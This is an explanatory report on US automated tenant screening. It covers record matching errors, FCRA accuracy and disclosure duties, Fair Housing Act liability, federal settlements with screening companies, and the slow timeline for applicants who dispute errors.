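# Accountability in Automated Tenant Screening and the Duties of AI Developers and Deployers

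## How automated tenant screening works and which laws govern it

Tenant screening is the check that a landlord makes on a rental applicant before agreeing to a lease, to find out whether the applicant can pay and whether anyone has evicted or prosecuted them. Landlords used to do this by reading a credit report and calling the previous landlord. Most landlords in the United States now use a screening company, which searches credit files, eviction cases and criminal records by computer and sells them a report, a flag or a score. The landlord, who may be the owner or a property manager acting for the owner, then accepts the applicant, refuses, or accepts with a condition such as an extra fee.

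Many refusals involve both a landlord and a screening company, and each has a reason to blame the other when a refusal is wrong or unfair. In 2016 WinnResidential, a national property manager, refused an application for an apartment in Connecticut because a screening product had flagged a criminal record. WinnResidential wrote in its refusal letter that the screening company had not made the decision. But in answering a discrimination complaint, it said it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it trusted the screening company's reports. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut, describes both statements in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026).

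### One application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment in a large building run by a national management company. She gives her name, date of birth and proof of income, consents to a background check and pays a fee. According to *Consumer Snapshot*, a bulletin from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), landlords often spend that fee on the screening report, so applicants often pay for a report they did not choose and may never see. A leasing agent then types her details into the screening company's system.

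Software then searches for the applicant's records. According to tenant screening guidance from the federal housing department, HUD (2024), a program compares the information she has disclosed with entries in many databases. Some are public, and the screening company buys others from court systems or from data aggregators, firms that collect records in bulk and resell them. This step can introduce errors in at least two ways. The program can match an applicant with a common name to a stranger's record, and a purchased dataset does not change after the day it was bought, so a case that a judge later dismissed may still appear open.

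The source of an inaccurate record can also go undisclosed. In October 2023, the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection agency, sued TransUnion's screening subsidiary. According to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the agencies alleged, among other things, that TransUnion had withheld the names of the third parties that provided inaccurate information.

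Once the software has its matches, the screening company delivers whatever the landlord ordered. CrimSAFE, the product in the Connecticut case, lets the landlord decide whether building staff see the full record or only that a record exists. At WinnResidential, management could read the details but the on-site manager could not. If the landlord rejects an applicant, CrimSAFE can generate a template for the adverse action notice, the letter a landlord must send when it turns someone down because of a screening report. The landlord can edit the template and decides whether and when to send it.

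When the product is a score, the landlord may only compare it with a cut-off. Cut-offs change with the market. TransUnion's *Rental Demand Softened in Late 2025 as Applications Dropped* (2026) reports that property managers lowered theirs by an average of 6 points as they tried to keep their buildings full with fewer applicants. An applicant just below the cut-off in one season could pass in the next with the same history.

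Knowledge and control sit unevenly along this chain:

| Party | Usually sees | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Record supplier (a court system or data aggregator) | The records it sells | Those records, but not the copies it has already sold |
| Screening company | The applicant's details, the matched records, its own software | How the software matches; the formula behind any score; the default settings and the options open to the landlord |
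| Landlord's head office | The underlying records, or only a score or recommendation, depending on the product | Criteria and cut-offs, within those options; what building staff see; the final answer |
| On-site leasing agent | Sometimes no more than a "lease decision" or a note that records exist | Whatever head office leaves to the agent |
| Applicant | The refusal notice and, on request, the screening company's file on them | Errors in the file, by disputing them |

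Applicants may not know that the screening company exists. *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a survey of about 1,000 renters and 400 landlords in California by the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 3 per cent of renters could name the company that screened them, while 76 per cent named their landlord or property manager. Identifying the company is harder when one service passes on reports from others. Landlords in the survey most often used Zillow, the property listings site, which had no score of its own and passed on a credit history from Experian and a background check from Contemporary Information Corp. A renter who correctly named Zillow might still not know which company held an incorrect record.

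### Reports, filters and scores

Much of the legal argument turns on what exactly the screening company handed over.

A full report typically contains credit information and court records. HUD found that reports tend to include eviction filings regardless of how the case ended, and criminal entries ranging from felonies to traffic tickets. The screening company's job is to find the records and match them to the right person, and the landlord decides how much weight to give them.

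With a record filter, the landlord chooses in advance which of those records matter, and the software flags any applicant who has one. CrimSAFE's users choose by the type, seriousness and age of the offence. The landlord sets the rule, but the company sorts offences into the categories the landlord chooses from. As HUD pointed out about screening products in general, the company also decides whether to offer default settings and how wide a range of choices to allow. A landlord who keeps the defaults has in practice adopted the company's rule.

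A tenant score also includes the screening company's judgement of the applicant. The company's formula turns the applicant's history into a single number, and the landlord picks a cut-off, perhaps without knowing which facts affected the number or by how much. Some companies build the formula with machine learning. In HUD's example, a model receives data on past tenants, some of whom were evicted, and identifies the variables associated with eviction, which the company then uses to screen new applicants. A 2019 sample report from Naborly, a company since bought by a competitor, rated applicants for the risk of late payment, property damage, early departure and eviction, and TechEquity could find no explanation of the data behind such ratings. Advocacy groups told the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, for its *Rental Housing* (2025) that owners and renters may be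 unable to spot an error in a recommendation when nobody has disclosed the data or the weights.

Real products blur these distinctions. RentGrow, another screening company, puts a letter grade at the top of the applicant's reports. CrimSAFE, a filter, labels its result a "lease decision". A leasing agent sees the same instruction to decline whether it comes from a rule that head office wrote or a formula that only the screening company has seen, so the label doesn't reliably show who made the judgement. Courts have looked beyond the label. In 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let a discrimination claim proceed against SafeRent, which sold a score. In February 2026 the Second Circuit held that CoreLogic, which sold CrimSAFE, had not caused the refusal in Connecticut.

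### Leasing assistants, and how common all this is

Before anyone applies, some landlords also use AI leasing assistants, which are chat or voice programs that answer enquiries, book viewings and sort enquirers. These assistants need no credit file or court record, so they are not screening products in the ordinary sense. But an assistant that replies promptly to one enquirer and puts off another, such as a parent with small children, influences who applies. Lawyers have begun to treat this as a separate problem, as in Rusovski's *Managing New Fair Housing Risks Of AI Leasing Agents* (2026).

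It is hard to know how many landlords use such assistants. EliseAI, which sells one, commissioned a survey of 350 decision-makers at US apartment operators and reports that 89% use AI in their operations. EliseAI has a commercial interest in that figure, and "operations" covers much more than leasing. Bajomo's *From Curiosity to Capability* summarises research by the National Apartment Association, the landlords' trade body. Respondents in 2025 saw the greatest effect of AI in marketing, leasing and messages to residents, though some still used none. More than half used general-purpose AI tools that anyone can sign up for. They probably used these mostly for drafting and correspondence, but such use also involves the developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, which were not designed with housing in mind.

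The figures on tenant screening itself are older but firmer. *AI + Tenant Screening*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, reports that more than 90% of landlords use a screening system on applicants. HUD estimates that the industry has hundreds of companies earning about $1 billion a year, while TechEquity puts it at as many as 2,000 companies and $1.3 billion. There seems to be no exact count. HUD relied on the CFPB's 2022 *Tenant Background Checks Market Report*, which drew on public information about 17 companies. The bureau said it could not be certain that this sample was representative in a market of a few large firms and hundreds of small ones.

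TechEquity's survey is the best evidence on what landlords receive and what they do with it. About 59% received the underlying records, half received a recommendation and 27% received a risk score; landlords could choose more than one answer. For 38%, a score or a recommendation was all they received. When TechEquity asked landlords how they used these, 37% said they followed them and 60% said they reviewed each one individually. Landlords with one to four units made up 57% of the sample and 62% of those who followed them, a modest difference. All of this is self-reported and comes from a single state. TechEquity also says nearly two-thirds of landlords received an "AI-generated" score or recommendation, but it asked what landlords received, and they would seldom know how the screening company had produced it. It is safer to say that nearly two-thirds received a score or recommendation, however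 it was produced.

### The two statutes

Congress wrote the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 with credit bureaus in mind, but it also covers tenant screening companies because they assemble information about consumers and supply it to others. A landlord needs a legitimate purpose to obtain a report and must tell the applicant when it takes adverse action based on it. The screening company must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports, and businesses that furnish information to it have their own accuracy duties. Applicants can request their files and dispute the contents. GAO counted about 26,700 tenant screening complaints to the CFPB between January 2019 and September 2022, of which about 17,200 concerned inaccurate information.

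The FTC and the CFPB share enforcement of the FCRA. The CFPB can sue for penalties itself, but the FTC has to seek them through the Justice Department. State officials and applicants can also bring cases, which matters more when the federal agencies reduce enforcement. In February 2025, a union of federal employees sued over the CFPB acting director's decisions on staffing and enforcement, and the litigation was ongoing as GAO prepared its report.

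The Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 prohibits housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or the presence of children. It covers both deliberate discrimination and disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. A landlord who rejects an applicant can violate the FHA even if the record behind the decision is accurate, while a company that attributes someone else's eviction to an applicant may violate the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) without discriminating against anyone.

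The FHA is less clear about who can be liable, since it has no category for companies that merely advise on a rental. In its 2024 guidance, HUD took the position that anyone who plays a substantial role in a housing decision can be liable, including a screening company, and that a landlord stays responsible even after outsourcing most of the work. The Second Circuit accepted that the Act does not exclude particular kinds of defendant, but still required that the defendant cause the refusal. In February 2025, GAO noticed that the guidance was no longer on HUD's website. Officials said that they were reviewing guidance for consistency with an executive order, and also that they were updating the site and the guidance remained in effect.

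HUD investigates complaints under the FHA and tries to settle them. If it cannot, the Justice Department may take the case to court, and it can also bring its own cases. State and local agencies enforce fair housing law too, and private plaintiffs can sue, often with help from non-profit fair housing groups. The balance among these enforcers has shifted. In a September 2025 memorandum, described by the legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, HUD announced that it would prioritize cases with clear evidence of intentional discrimination, which few disputes over screening software will have. In July 2026, it withdrew another 13 guidance documents, most of them on interpreting and enforcing the Act (Williams, 2026, *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*).

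Private groups do much of the remaining enforcement work, with less money. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 complaints processed by these groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. The figures cover all types of housing complaints, and HUD refused to supply its own data. The Alliance, whose members are among the affected groups, attributes cuts in the groups' services to federal attempts to defund them and warns against interpreting the lower total as a drop in discrimination.

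Newer laws on automated decisions divide the parties differently, into developers and deployers. A developer builds a decision system or makes it available to others, and a deployer uses one to make or guide decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027, defines the terms along these lines and applies them to residential leases. A company that sells a tenant score would normally be the developer, and the landlord who consults it the deployer. A record filter is harder to classify, because the company builds the software and the landlord supplies the rule. Neither the FCRA nor the FHA uses these terms, and having written the software does not settle a firm's position under either. Under the FCRA it matters whether the firm assembled reports on consumers or acted on one, and under the FHA whether its conduct led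 to the discriminatory refusal.

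## Accurate records: the screening company's duty

Most tenant screening companies are "consumer reporting agencies" under the FCRA. Section 607(b) of the Act (15 U.S.C. 1681e(b)) requires these agencies to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information on the person a report covers.

A screening company must use reasonable procedures to achieve "maximum possible accuracy", but it does not have to guarantee that every report is true. A company that checks its matches carefully but occasionally attributes a stranger's eviction to an applicant has not necessarily broken the law. A company that never checks is in a much worse position, even if most of its reports are right. Government lawyers therefore build their cases around a company's methods and use the wrong reports as evidence that the methods were poor.

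The FCRA also limits the age of reported records, whatever procedures a company follows. Screening companies generally may not report eviction records, or criminal records without a conviction, that are more than seven years old, even if the records are accurate.

Applicants have difficulty protecting themselves from errors, and landlords have little reason to look for them. Richa Dasgupta, a deputy enforcement director at the CFPB, told Jones that renters have little power in the relationship (*TransUnion accused of illegal practice with rental background checks*). The screening companies' customers are landlords, who usually do not know whether the information is accurate.

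Congress did not spell out which procedures are reasonable. Four federal actions since 2018 are the best evidence of what enforcers consider reasonable. All four settled, so no judge has decided whether the procedures in question were unlawful.

| Company | Main alleged faults | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage (2018) | Loose matching of applicants to criminal records | $3 million penalty |
| AppFolio (2020) | Passing on a supplier's records without adequate checks; reporting records more than seven years old | $4.25 million penalty |
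| TransUnion (2023) | Duplicate, sealed and wrongly reported eviction cases; not naming suppliers | $11 million for applicants and a $4 million penalty |
| RentGrow (2026) | Duplicate entries; undisclosed sources; mishandled disputes | $2.25 million penalty |

### Matching the wrong person

RealPage searched criminal records by the applicant's name and date of birth. The FTC, which brought the case, said the software required an identical last name but only a near match on first name, middle name or birth date. It would have matched an Anthony Jones born on 15 October 1967 to an Antony, an Antonio and an Antoinette Jones born the same day. FTC staff wrote in a post for businesses that it would also have matched him to an Anthony Jones born exactly a year later. The agency alleged that from 2012 until September 2017 RealPage applied only limited filters to these results and had no procedure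 for assessing their accuracy. Some landlords received reports that wrongly listed applicants as registered sex offenders.

Such errors add up quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a screening company searches by surname and birth date for Laura Brown, who has no criminal record, in a database of 10 million people who do. One person in 250 in the database has the surname Brown, or 40,000 people. If their birth dates fall evenly over 50 years, or about 18,250 days, an average of 2.2 of them were born on any given date. If the software also accepts birth dates exactly a year earlier or later, it checks three dates instead of one and finds an average of 40,000 × 3 ÷ 18,250, or about 6.6 Browns, none of whom is Laura.

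Matching on the first name as well as the surname helps a lot. Suppose one Brown in 100 is named Laura, and five in 100 are named Laura, Lauren, Laurie or another name the software treats as close enough.

| What the software requires | False matches for Laura Brown |
|---|---|
| Surname, and birth date exact or one year out | 6.6 in every search |
| The same, plus a similar first name | 1 in every 3 searches |
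| The same, plus an identical first name | 1 in every 15 searches |
| Surname, identical first name and exact birth date | 1 in every 46 searches |

Even the strictest of these rules produces false matches for some applicants named Laura Brown, and reducing them would require a middle name or an old address. For an applicant whose surname only 100 people in the database share, the loosest rule produces about one false match in 60 searches. A company that tested its software on a mixture of names might therefore think it was accurate and miss the higher error rate for applicants named Brown.

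Loose searches are useful because court records contain misspelt names and mistyped dates, so a strict rule misses real convictions that landlords pay to find. The FTC's complaint was less about RealPage's broad search than about its failure to narrow the results enough, even for common names.

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and said it had settled to avoid the expense of litigation. It said the FTC had questioned only "a minuscule fraction" of its results, all from before it released new matching software in September 2017, and that the settlement did not require it to change its current practices. The fraction may be that small overall, but people with common surnames bear most of the errors. RealPage also argued that most courts do not make social security or driver's licence numbers available. This is a difficulty for the whole industry and helps explain why false matches occur, but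 it is a weaker explanation for not checking for them. RealPage also objected that the FTC could not identify any earlier guidance or precedent that it should have followed. That was a fair point in 2018, and the CFPB later tried to supply some guidance.

### Passing on another company's data

AppFolio sold reports to thousands of property management companies but bought its criminal and eviction records from CoreLogic, which later defended the Connecticut discrimination case. Under the FCRA this made AppFolio a "reseller": a consumer reporting agency that merges information from other agencies' databases without keeping a database of its own. The Department of Justice, acting on behalf of the FTC, alleged in its *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) that AppFolio generally relied on CoreLogic to match records to applicants but knew little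 about how it did so.

AppFolio's contract with CoreLogic made that reliance hard to defend. CoreLogic provided its services "as is" and would not guarantee that the information was accurate or complete. It also warned that some criminal records would appear to match an applicant but belong to someone else. AppFolio agreed to make commercially reasonable efforts to verify the results, or to have its customers do so, before anyone took adverse action. But AppFolio was relying on CoreLogic, and the landlord had presumably bought a report to avoid checking the records.

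The government argued that AppFolio had to check the records. A company that sells a report needs its own reasonable procedures for assessing what goes into it, no matter who collected the records or what the supplier's contract disclaims. A supplier that is itself a consumer reporting agency owes the same duty for the reports it sells, but the government sued only AppFolio in this case.

The alleged failures also suggest what checking involves. AppFolio should have compared the identifying details on each record with the applicant's and looked for results that plainly mixed up several people. It should have had ways to check that the outcome and offence description were correct, and to remove repeated entries for one case. A reseller can do much of this without seeing the supplier's software. The government said some reports contained records of people with a different date of birth, or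 with a name that was neither a nickname nor a slight misspelling of the applicant's. Applicants disputed these entries, but AppFolio did not make changes that solved the problem.

AppFolio (2020) admitted no wrongdoing. It said it had designed its practices to provide maximum possible accuracy, and that in about April 2019 it had changed its main records supplier and further developed its screening practices. A better supplier would reduce errors, but the allegation concerned AppFolio's own checks. The settlement required it to maintain reasonable procedures for ensuring accuracy and to stop reporting eviction and non-conviction records more than seven years old.

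The FTC approved the settlement by four votes to one. The dissenting commissioner, Rohit Chopra, wrote that AppFolio's conduct "goes beyond sloppy" and called it "suspicious" (Chopra 2020). All of the $4.25 million went to the Treasury. The privacy group EPIC objected in *FTC Settlement Over Tenant Screening Algorithm Lacks Safeguards, Redress for Victims* (2020) that the people AppFolio had misreported received nothing. AppFolio, which had thousands of business customers, paid the equivalent of the maximum penalty for about 1,050 violations, then $4,063 each.

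### Eviction cases counted twice

In an eviction case, the landlord files, the court may enter a judgment or dismiss the case, and the tenant sometimes pays what is owed. According to the FTC, TransUnion's screening subsidiary often reported these events separately until April 2021, which made one case look like several. It also reported filings without mentioning that the court had dismissed the case, and sometimes reported a dismissal as a judgment for the landlord. It listed the amount the landlord had claimed as the "Judgment Amount," though the court could have awarded a different amount. It had no reasonable procedures to keep out sealed cases, which a court has closed to the public.

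The records came from LexisNexis, another data company. The FTC and CFPB repeated the argument from the AppFolio case, alleging that TransUnion had not taken steps to ensure the data it received was accurate. They also sued the parent company of the subsidiary that sold the reports. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law blog, they alleged that the parent ran the subsidiary as a business unit and managed its FCRA compliance.

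TransUnion accepted more detailed obligations than RealPage or AppFolio had. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2023) requires it to have written procedures to keep out sealed records, repeated filings and eviction cases without a final outcome. The only sums it may report are final judgments and payments towards them. It must monitor disputes for recurring errors, trace their causes and raise them with its suppliers if necessary. A compliance committee must meet at least quarterly and report to the parent company's board. TransUnion must also tell applicants who ask for their files where the records came from.

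The $11 million went to two groups. One was people whose disputes since December 2015 had led TransUnion to change certain details of an eviction record. The other was people whom TransUnion had recommended refusing since September 2016 because of an eviction record, if it held a record on them with no final outcome. The second group did not have to show that anything in the report was false. TransUnion could not make recipients give up the right to sue in exchange for the money. It also could not have an insurer or anyone else reimburse it for the $4 million penalty.

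TransUnion neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It said that it had worked with the agencies on changes that would soon become the industry standard, and that the settlement reflected the agencies' "evolving regulatory objectives". That description is reasonable for the ban on unresolved cases, which went further than the earlier settlements. It is less convincing for duplicates and wrong outcomes, because the government had listed both in the AppFolio complaint three years before.

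The newest case, against RentGrow, also centres on duplicates. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 9 July, alleges that RentGrow often received records from its suppliers with the events of each case properly grouped, and then discarded the grouping. According to the complaint, RentGrow presented one applicant's two eviction cases as three. In another report, it listed 15 criminal charges across seven records, some of them duplicates, and determined that the applicant did not meet the landlord's criteria. When the applicant protested that none of the records was theirs, RentGrow removed all 15 charges and changed its result from denial to acceptance.

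AppFolio allegedly passed on a supplier's errors without catching them, while RentGrow allegedly introduced errors into data that was correct when it arrived. The accuracy duty therefore covers a report's layout as well as its contents, because a leasing agent who sees six numbered entries will probably assume they are six separate records.

RentGrow had also dismissed some disputes as "invalid". When an applicant disputes an entry, a reseller has five business days to work out whether its own conduct caused the error. If so, it must correct or delete the entry within 20 days of the applicant's notice; otherwise it must pass the dispute to the agency that supplied the record. The government alleged that RentGrow did neither when applicants disputed duplicate entries or records that had changed since it prepared the report. RentGrow partly changed this policy in January 2024, but in March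 it confirmed that it would still reject disputes over later changes to civil court records, which include eviction cases. It also told some applicants that it had notified the property of a correction, when it had told the landlord only that the screening result had not changed.

According to the FTC, RentGrow will pay $2.25 million, all of it as a penalty. That equals the maximum penalty for about 450 violations, at the current $4,983 each. The proposed order would prohibit the company from misrepresenting what it tells landlords after a successful dispute.

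### What applicants have won for themselves

Of the four federal settlements, only the one involving the CFPB paid applicants. Otherwise, compensation has depended on private lawsuits, usually class actions.

The closest parallel to the federal cases is a consolidated class action in Georgia against TransUnion's screening subsidiary. *Class Seals $11.5M Deal To End TransUnion Screening Suit* (Holtzman, 2022) reports that the plaintiffs announced an $11.5 million settlement in September 2022. *Trans Union Settles for $15 Million with CFPB and FTC* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023) notes that the plaintiffs had raised many of the same issues that the agencies later did. The court gave final approval in October 2023, the same month as the federal order.

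*Class Action Alleges TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions Submitted Grossly Inaccurate Report* describes that settlement's two classes. The larger one covers everyone about whom the company reported a criminal or landlord-tenant record from November 2016 until two years after it changes its policies. Its members benefit from those changes. The $11.5 million is for people in several narrower groups, including one for age mismatches, an error that a proper check of birth dates should catch.

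In an earlier case, the plaintiffs said TransUnion had wrongly linked people to terrorist or criminal watch lists. According to Spicer (2017), the proposed settlement set aside $8 million and offered $400 to each person with an "Alert List" entry in a tenant report from February 2012 to December 2013. At that rate the fund could pay at most 20,000 people. The lead plaintiff, Patel, said a landlord had refused his application because of the report (Top Class Actions' *TransUnion Alert List Class Action Settlement*). TransUnion denied the allegations. The $400 was within the $100 to $1,000 that the FCRA allows for a violation, but class members would receive the same amount whether or not they had lost an apartment.

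Outdated records have also led to litigation. In *McIntyre v. RealPage Inc*, a proposed class action over the company's On-Site reports, the plaintiff compared tenant screening with ordinary credit reporting. In July 2017, the three big credit bureaus stopped including civil judgments that did not meet the standards in their agreement with the New York Attorney General. The comparison suggests that a large reporting company can leave out court data it cannot keep reliable, though a landlord looking for past evictions may value it more than a credit card issuer does.

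### Federal policy since 2025

In 2021 the CFPB began to supply the guidance that RealPage had found missing. It issued an advisory opinion, a statement of how it interprets the law, that matching records by name alone is not a reasonable procedure. RealPage had used birth dates too, so this would not have settled its case. Under the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024), issued that January, a screening company needed procedures to prevent duplicates, to include the outcome of any court case it reported if one was available, and to exclude records that the law had closed to the public. The CFPB also explained that the seven-year limit on reporting a criminal charge that did not end in conviction runs from the date of the charge. A charge from March 2016 that prosecutors dropped in 2018 therefore had to disappear from reports in March 2023, not 2025.

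As evidence of the problem, the CFPB cited research by Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart on the background reports of 101 people. In those reports, 74% of the criminal charges had no match in official state records. The sample is small, and some charges may lack a match because the state's own records are incomplete. One report is harder to explain that way, because it attributed 50 charges to a person who had two drug convictions.

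On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both opinions, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau gave three general reasons for all the withdrawals. It now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It was also cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, so it had less need of guidance. Finally, it did not think that reliance on the documents justified keeping them. The bureau added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it might reissue some of the documents.

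The withdrawal did not change section 607(b), and applicants can still sue under it. But they have lost an official interpretation to cite in court, which matters because the statute does not define "reasonable". The National Consumer Law Center's *Two New CFPB Advisory Opinions Facilitate Private FCRA Litigation* had presented the 2024 opinion as a tool for such cases, and the group has since argued for the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents. A judge may well still find the bureau's reasoning on duplicates persuasive, since listing one conviction twice is inaccurate in any ordinary sense of the word.

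The FTC has continued to bring cases. Its commissioners approved the RentGrow settlement 2–0, and Christopher Mufarrige, head of its consumer protection bureau, said that background report companies have a legal responsibility to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy. However, the investigation began before January 2024, so the case is better evidence that the FTC will finish existing investigations than that it will open new ones. Its latest action on rentals does not concern screening. In November 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it and four states had accused Progress Residential, the country's largest manager of single-family rental homes, of charging renters hidden fees.

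If the CFPB stays out of this area, applicants are also less likely to receive money from federal cases. In the TransUnion case, redress went through the bureau, which had to approve the plan for paying people. Chopra, who had opposed the AppFolio settlement at the FTC, was the CFPB's director by then.

### When the report is right

Even if every applicant's RentGrow report had listed the right cases, each once and with its outcome, landlords would still have refused some people unfairly.

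The accuracy duty covers some statements that are literally true. The CFPB considered it misleading to report an eviction filing without saying that the case was dismissed. Screening companies must also leave out sealed convictions, even though the convictions happened. TransUnion accepted a further limit when it agreed not to report an eviction case until there was a final outcome.

Suppose an applicant lost her job five years ago, fell behind on rent, lost an eviction case and later paid the judgment in full. The screening company reports all of this correctly, including the payment. The landlord refuses everyone with an eviction judgment in the past seven years, so it refuses her. Neither the screening company nor the landlord has violated section 607(b), and she has no error to dispute. Whether the landlord's rule is sensible or lawful is a separate question, and the accuracy of her record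 can help the defence. In the Connecticut case, the Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic partly because its information was accurate.

The duty is harder to apply to tenant scores. All four federal actions concerned the handling of records, and none challenged a formula for rating applicants. The alleged faults in the AppFolio case were in matching and checking, although EPIC described it as a case about a faulty "algorithm". If a stranger's eviction lowers an applicant's score, the error is in the underlying record and the duty applies as usual. But a company can calculate a score correctly from correct records and still predict badly whether the applicant will pay the rent. It is unclear what "maximum possible accuracy" would mean for a prediction about one person, who may never get the chance to prove it wrong.

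Correcting an error may not change the result either. Some of the applicants whom RentGrow allegedly misled had won their disputes. RentGrow had removed the inaccurate or duplicate records, but the screening result was still a rejection for another reason.

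## Telling a rejected applicant why

An applicant can dispute a wrong record only after learning which screening company holds it. The FCRA requires the landlord to send an adverse action notice naming the company, and the company to disclose its file on request, but neither has to explain the refusal.

### What the landlord must send

Section 1681m of the U.S. Code applies when a landlord takes adverse action because of a consumer report, even if the report was only part of the reason. The landlord can give the notice orally, on paper or electronically, and the section sets no deadline. The notice must include:

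- the fact that the landlord has taken adverse action;
- the name, address and telephone number of the screening company that supplied the report;
- a statement that the screening company did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it;
- the applicant's right to a free copy of the report, on request within 60 days, and to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete;
- any credit score the landlord used, with its date, its provider, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered it, normally no more than four.

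The third item explains why WinnResidential's refusal letter in the Connecticut case said that the screening company had not made the decision. The FCRA requires that statement in every such notice, so its inclusion doesn't show that WinnResidential was trying to settle the question of blame.

The statement is accurate when a landlord has read a report and made its own decision, but less informative when the landlord simply follows a recommendation. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025), which added 100 landlords in Georgia and 100 in North Carolina, found that 36.5% of landlords followed recommendations without further review, almost the same share as in California alone. Applicants rejected by these landlords would still receive a notice that the screening company did not make the decision.

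The FCRA's duty to disclose a score covers credit scores, which the Act defines as the output of a statistical tool "used by a person who makes or arranges a loan" to predict credit behaviour such as default. A tenant score seems to fall outside that definition because companies build it for landlords. An applicant whose landlord relied on a tenant score may therefore learn neither the number nor what lowered it, though the applicant should learn both if the landlord relied on an ordinary credit score.

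If a landlord phones an applicant's previous landlord, hears a complaint and refuses the applicant because of it, no notice is required, because no consumer report is involved and section 1681m does not apply. Borrowers have more protection. If a lender refuses credit because of information from someone other than a consumer reporting agency, the borrower has 60 days to ask what kind of information it was.

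### What the screening company must disclose

Section 1681g, *Disclosures to consumers*, lets an applicant ask a screening company for all the information in their file, its sources, and the name of everyone who obtained a report on them for a rental in the past year. The company can ask for proof of identity first, which became an issue in the Connecticut case when Carmen Arroyo tried to get her son's file.

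A tenant-screening company does not have to disclose "risk scores or predictors". People have a separate right to see their credit scores, but only from companies that distribute scores for home loans or develop scores for credit providers. A company that sells only tenant scores could send an applicant every record it holds and leave out the score that led to the refusal.

If the applicant finds an error, section 1681i, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, requires the company to investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. The company must notify whoever supplied the record within five business days and delete or correct anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. An applicant who loses the dispute can add a short statement to the file, and the company must include or summarise that statement in later reports.

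The dispute right covers the completeness and accuracy of items in the file. It does not let an applicant argue that the company's formula gives too much weight to an old debt, or that the landlord's cut-off is too strict.

### Who counts as a source

Whether an applicant can correct a record may depend on knowing its source. Kevin Kelly and Karriem Bey applied for apartments in late 2018, and RealPage sent the landlords inaccurate reports on both. Kelly's report wrongly listed two drink-driving convictions and described an outdated vehicle inspection tag as a misdemeanour. Bey's report listed an erroneous eviction filing. Both landlords rejected the applications, although Kelly's landlord later relented.

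RealPage would not change the reports without proof and did not name the data companies that had sold it the records. Kelly struggled to find the court records because the case numbers in his report were wrong. Bey tried a public source, which denied him access because the records were sealed.

In *Kelly v. RealPage Inc* (Judge Krause, 2022), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, held that the two men could sue because they alleged that RealPage had withheld information the FCRA entitled them to and that this had hampered their attempts to correct the errors. RealPage objected that the men had done nothing with the suppliers' names after getting them through the lawsuit. The court considered this irrelevant because an applicant cannot know in advance where an error came from.

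The court also held that only a direct request from the applicant triggers the duty to disclose the file and its sources. Landlords could have RealPage send applicants a courtesy copy of the report, and about 2.2 million people received their reports by some route between September 2017 and November 2019. RealPage counted 16,659 people who had made a direct request through its web form, fewer than 1 in 100, though others had written or phoned. An applicant who downloads the courtesy copy may reasonably think it is the whole file and never ask for more. But the court did not require exact wording. According to Justia's *Kelly v. RealPage Inc* (2022), the lower court was wrong to separate people who had asked for a "report" from those who had asked for a "file".

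The court left open whether "sources" includes data companies. RealPage argued that the source of a court record is the court, not a company that merely collects such records. On that reading, an applicant could not trace an error that a data company introduced. The court noted that the mislabelled inspection tag in Kelly's report was such an error, which could have come only from the supplier or RealPage.

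Settlements have come closer to an answer than judgments have. In *TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, Inc. and Trans Union LLC*, the 2023 federal case, the CFPB and FTC treated the outside supplier as a source that TransUnion had to name. RealPage had already accepted a similar duty in a settlement that the court approved in February 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Stokes v. Realpage*, the company had to name its suppliers of criminal records to people who requested their files, but only for two years. The settlement also set aside $936,200 for people whose file disclosures had omitted the supplier, at up to $200 each.

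### Thirty days is too long

Suppose a landlord refuses an applicant because her report contains a stranger's eviction. The landlord sends the notice at once, and the screening company sends her file two days later. Both responses are quick, given that the landlord has no fixed deadline for the notice and section 1681g sets none for the company to send the file.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The landlord refuses her and emails the notice; she requests her file |
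| 3 | She receives the file and disputes the eviction |
| 5 | The landlord lets the apartment to someone else |
| 9 | Last day for the screening company to notify its supplier of the dispute |
| 32 | Last day for the company to finish investigating |
| 39 | Last day for the company to send her the result in writing |

If she sends more evidence during the investigation, the company may take up to 15 more days, which moves the deadline to day 47. If the company is a reseller and passes the dispute to its supplier, the supplier has its own 30 days, and she might not hear until about day 46. The company can also end the dispute by deleting the entry within three business days, but that could be day 8, when the apartment is already gone.

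Winning the dispute does not reopen the application. The screening company must tell the landlord about the deletion only if the applicant asks it to, and the FCRA does not require the landlord to hold the apartment or reconsider her. She has a better chance with the next landlord, provided that landlord uses the same company or the supplier has also corrected its records. The CFPB reported that some renters who tried to correct their reports found the same bad information in later ones. Section 1681i requires a company to have procedures that keep a deleted item from reappearing in its own files, but another company may have bought the same record.

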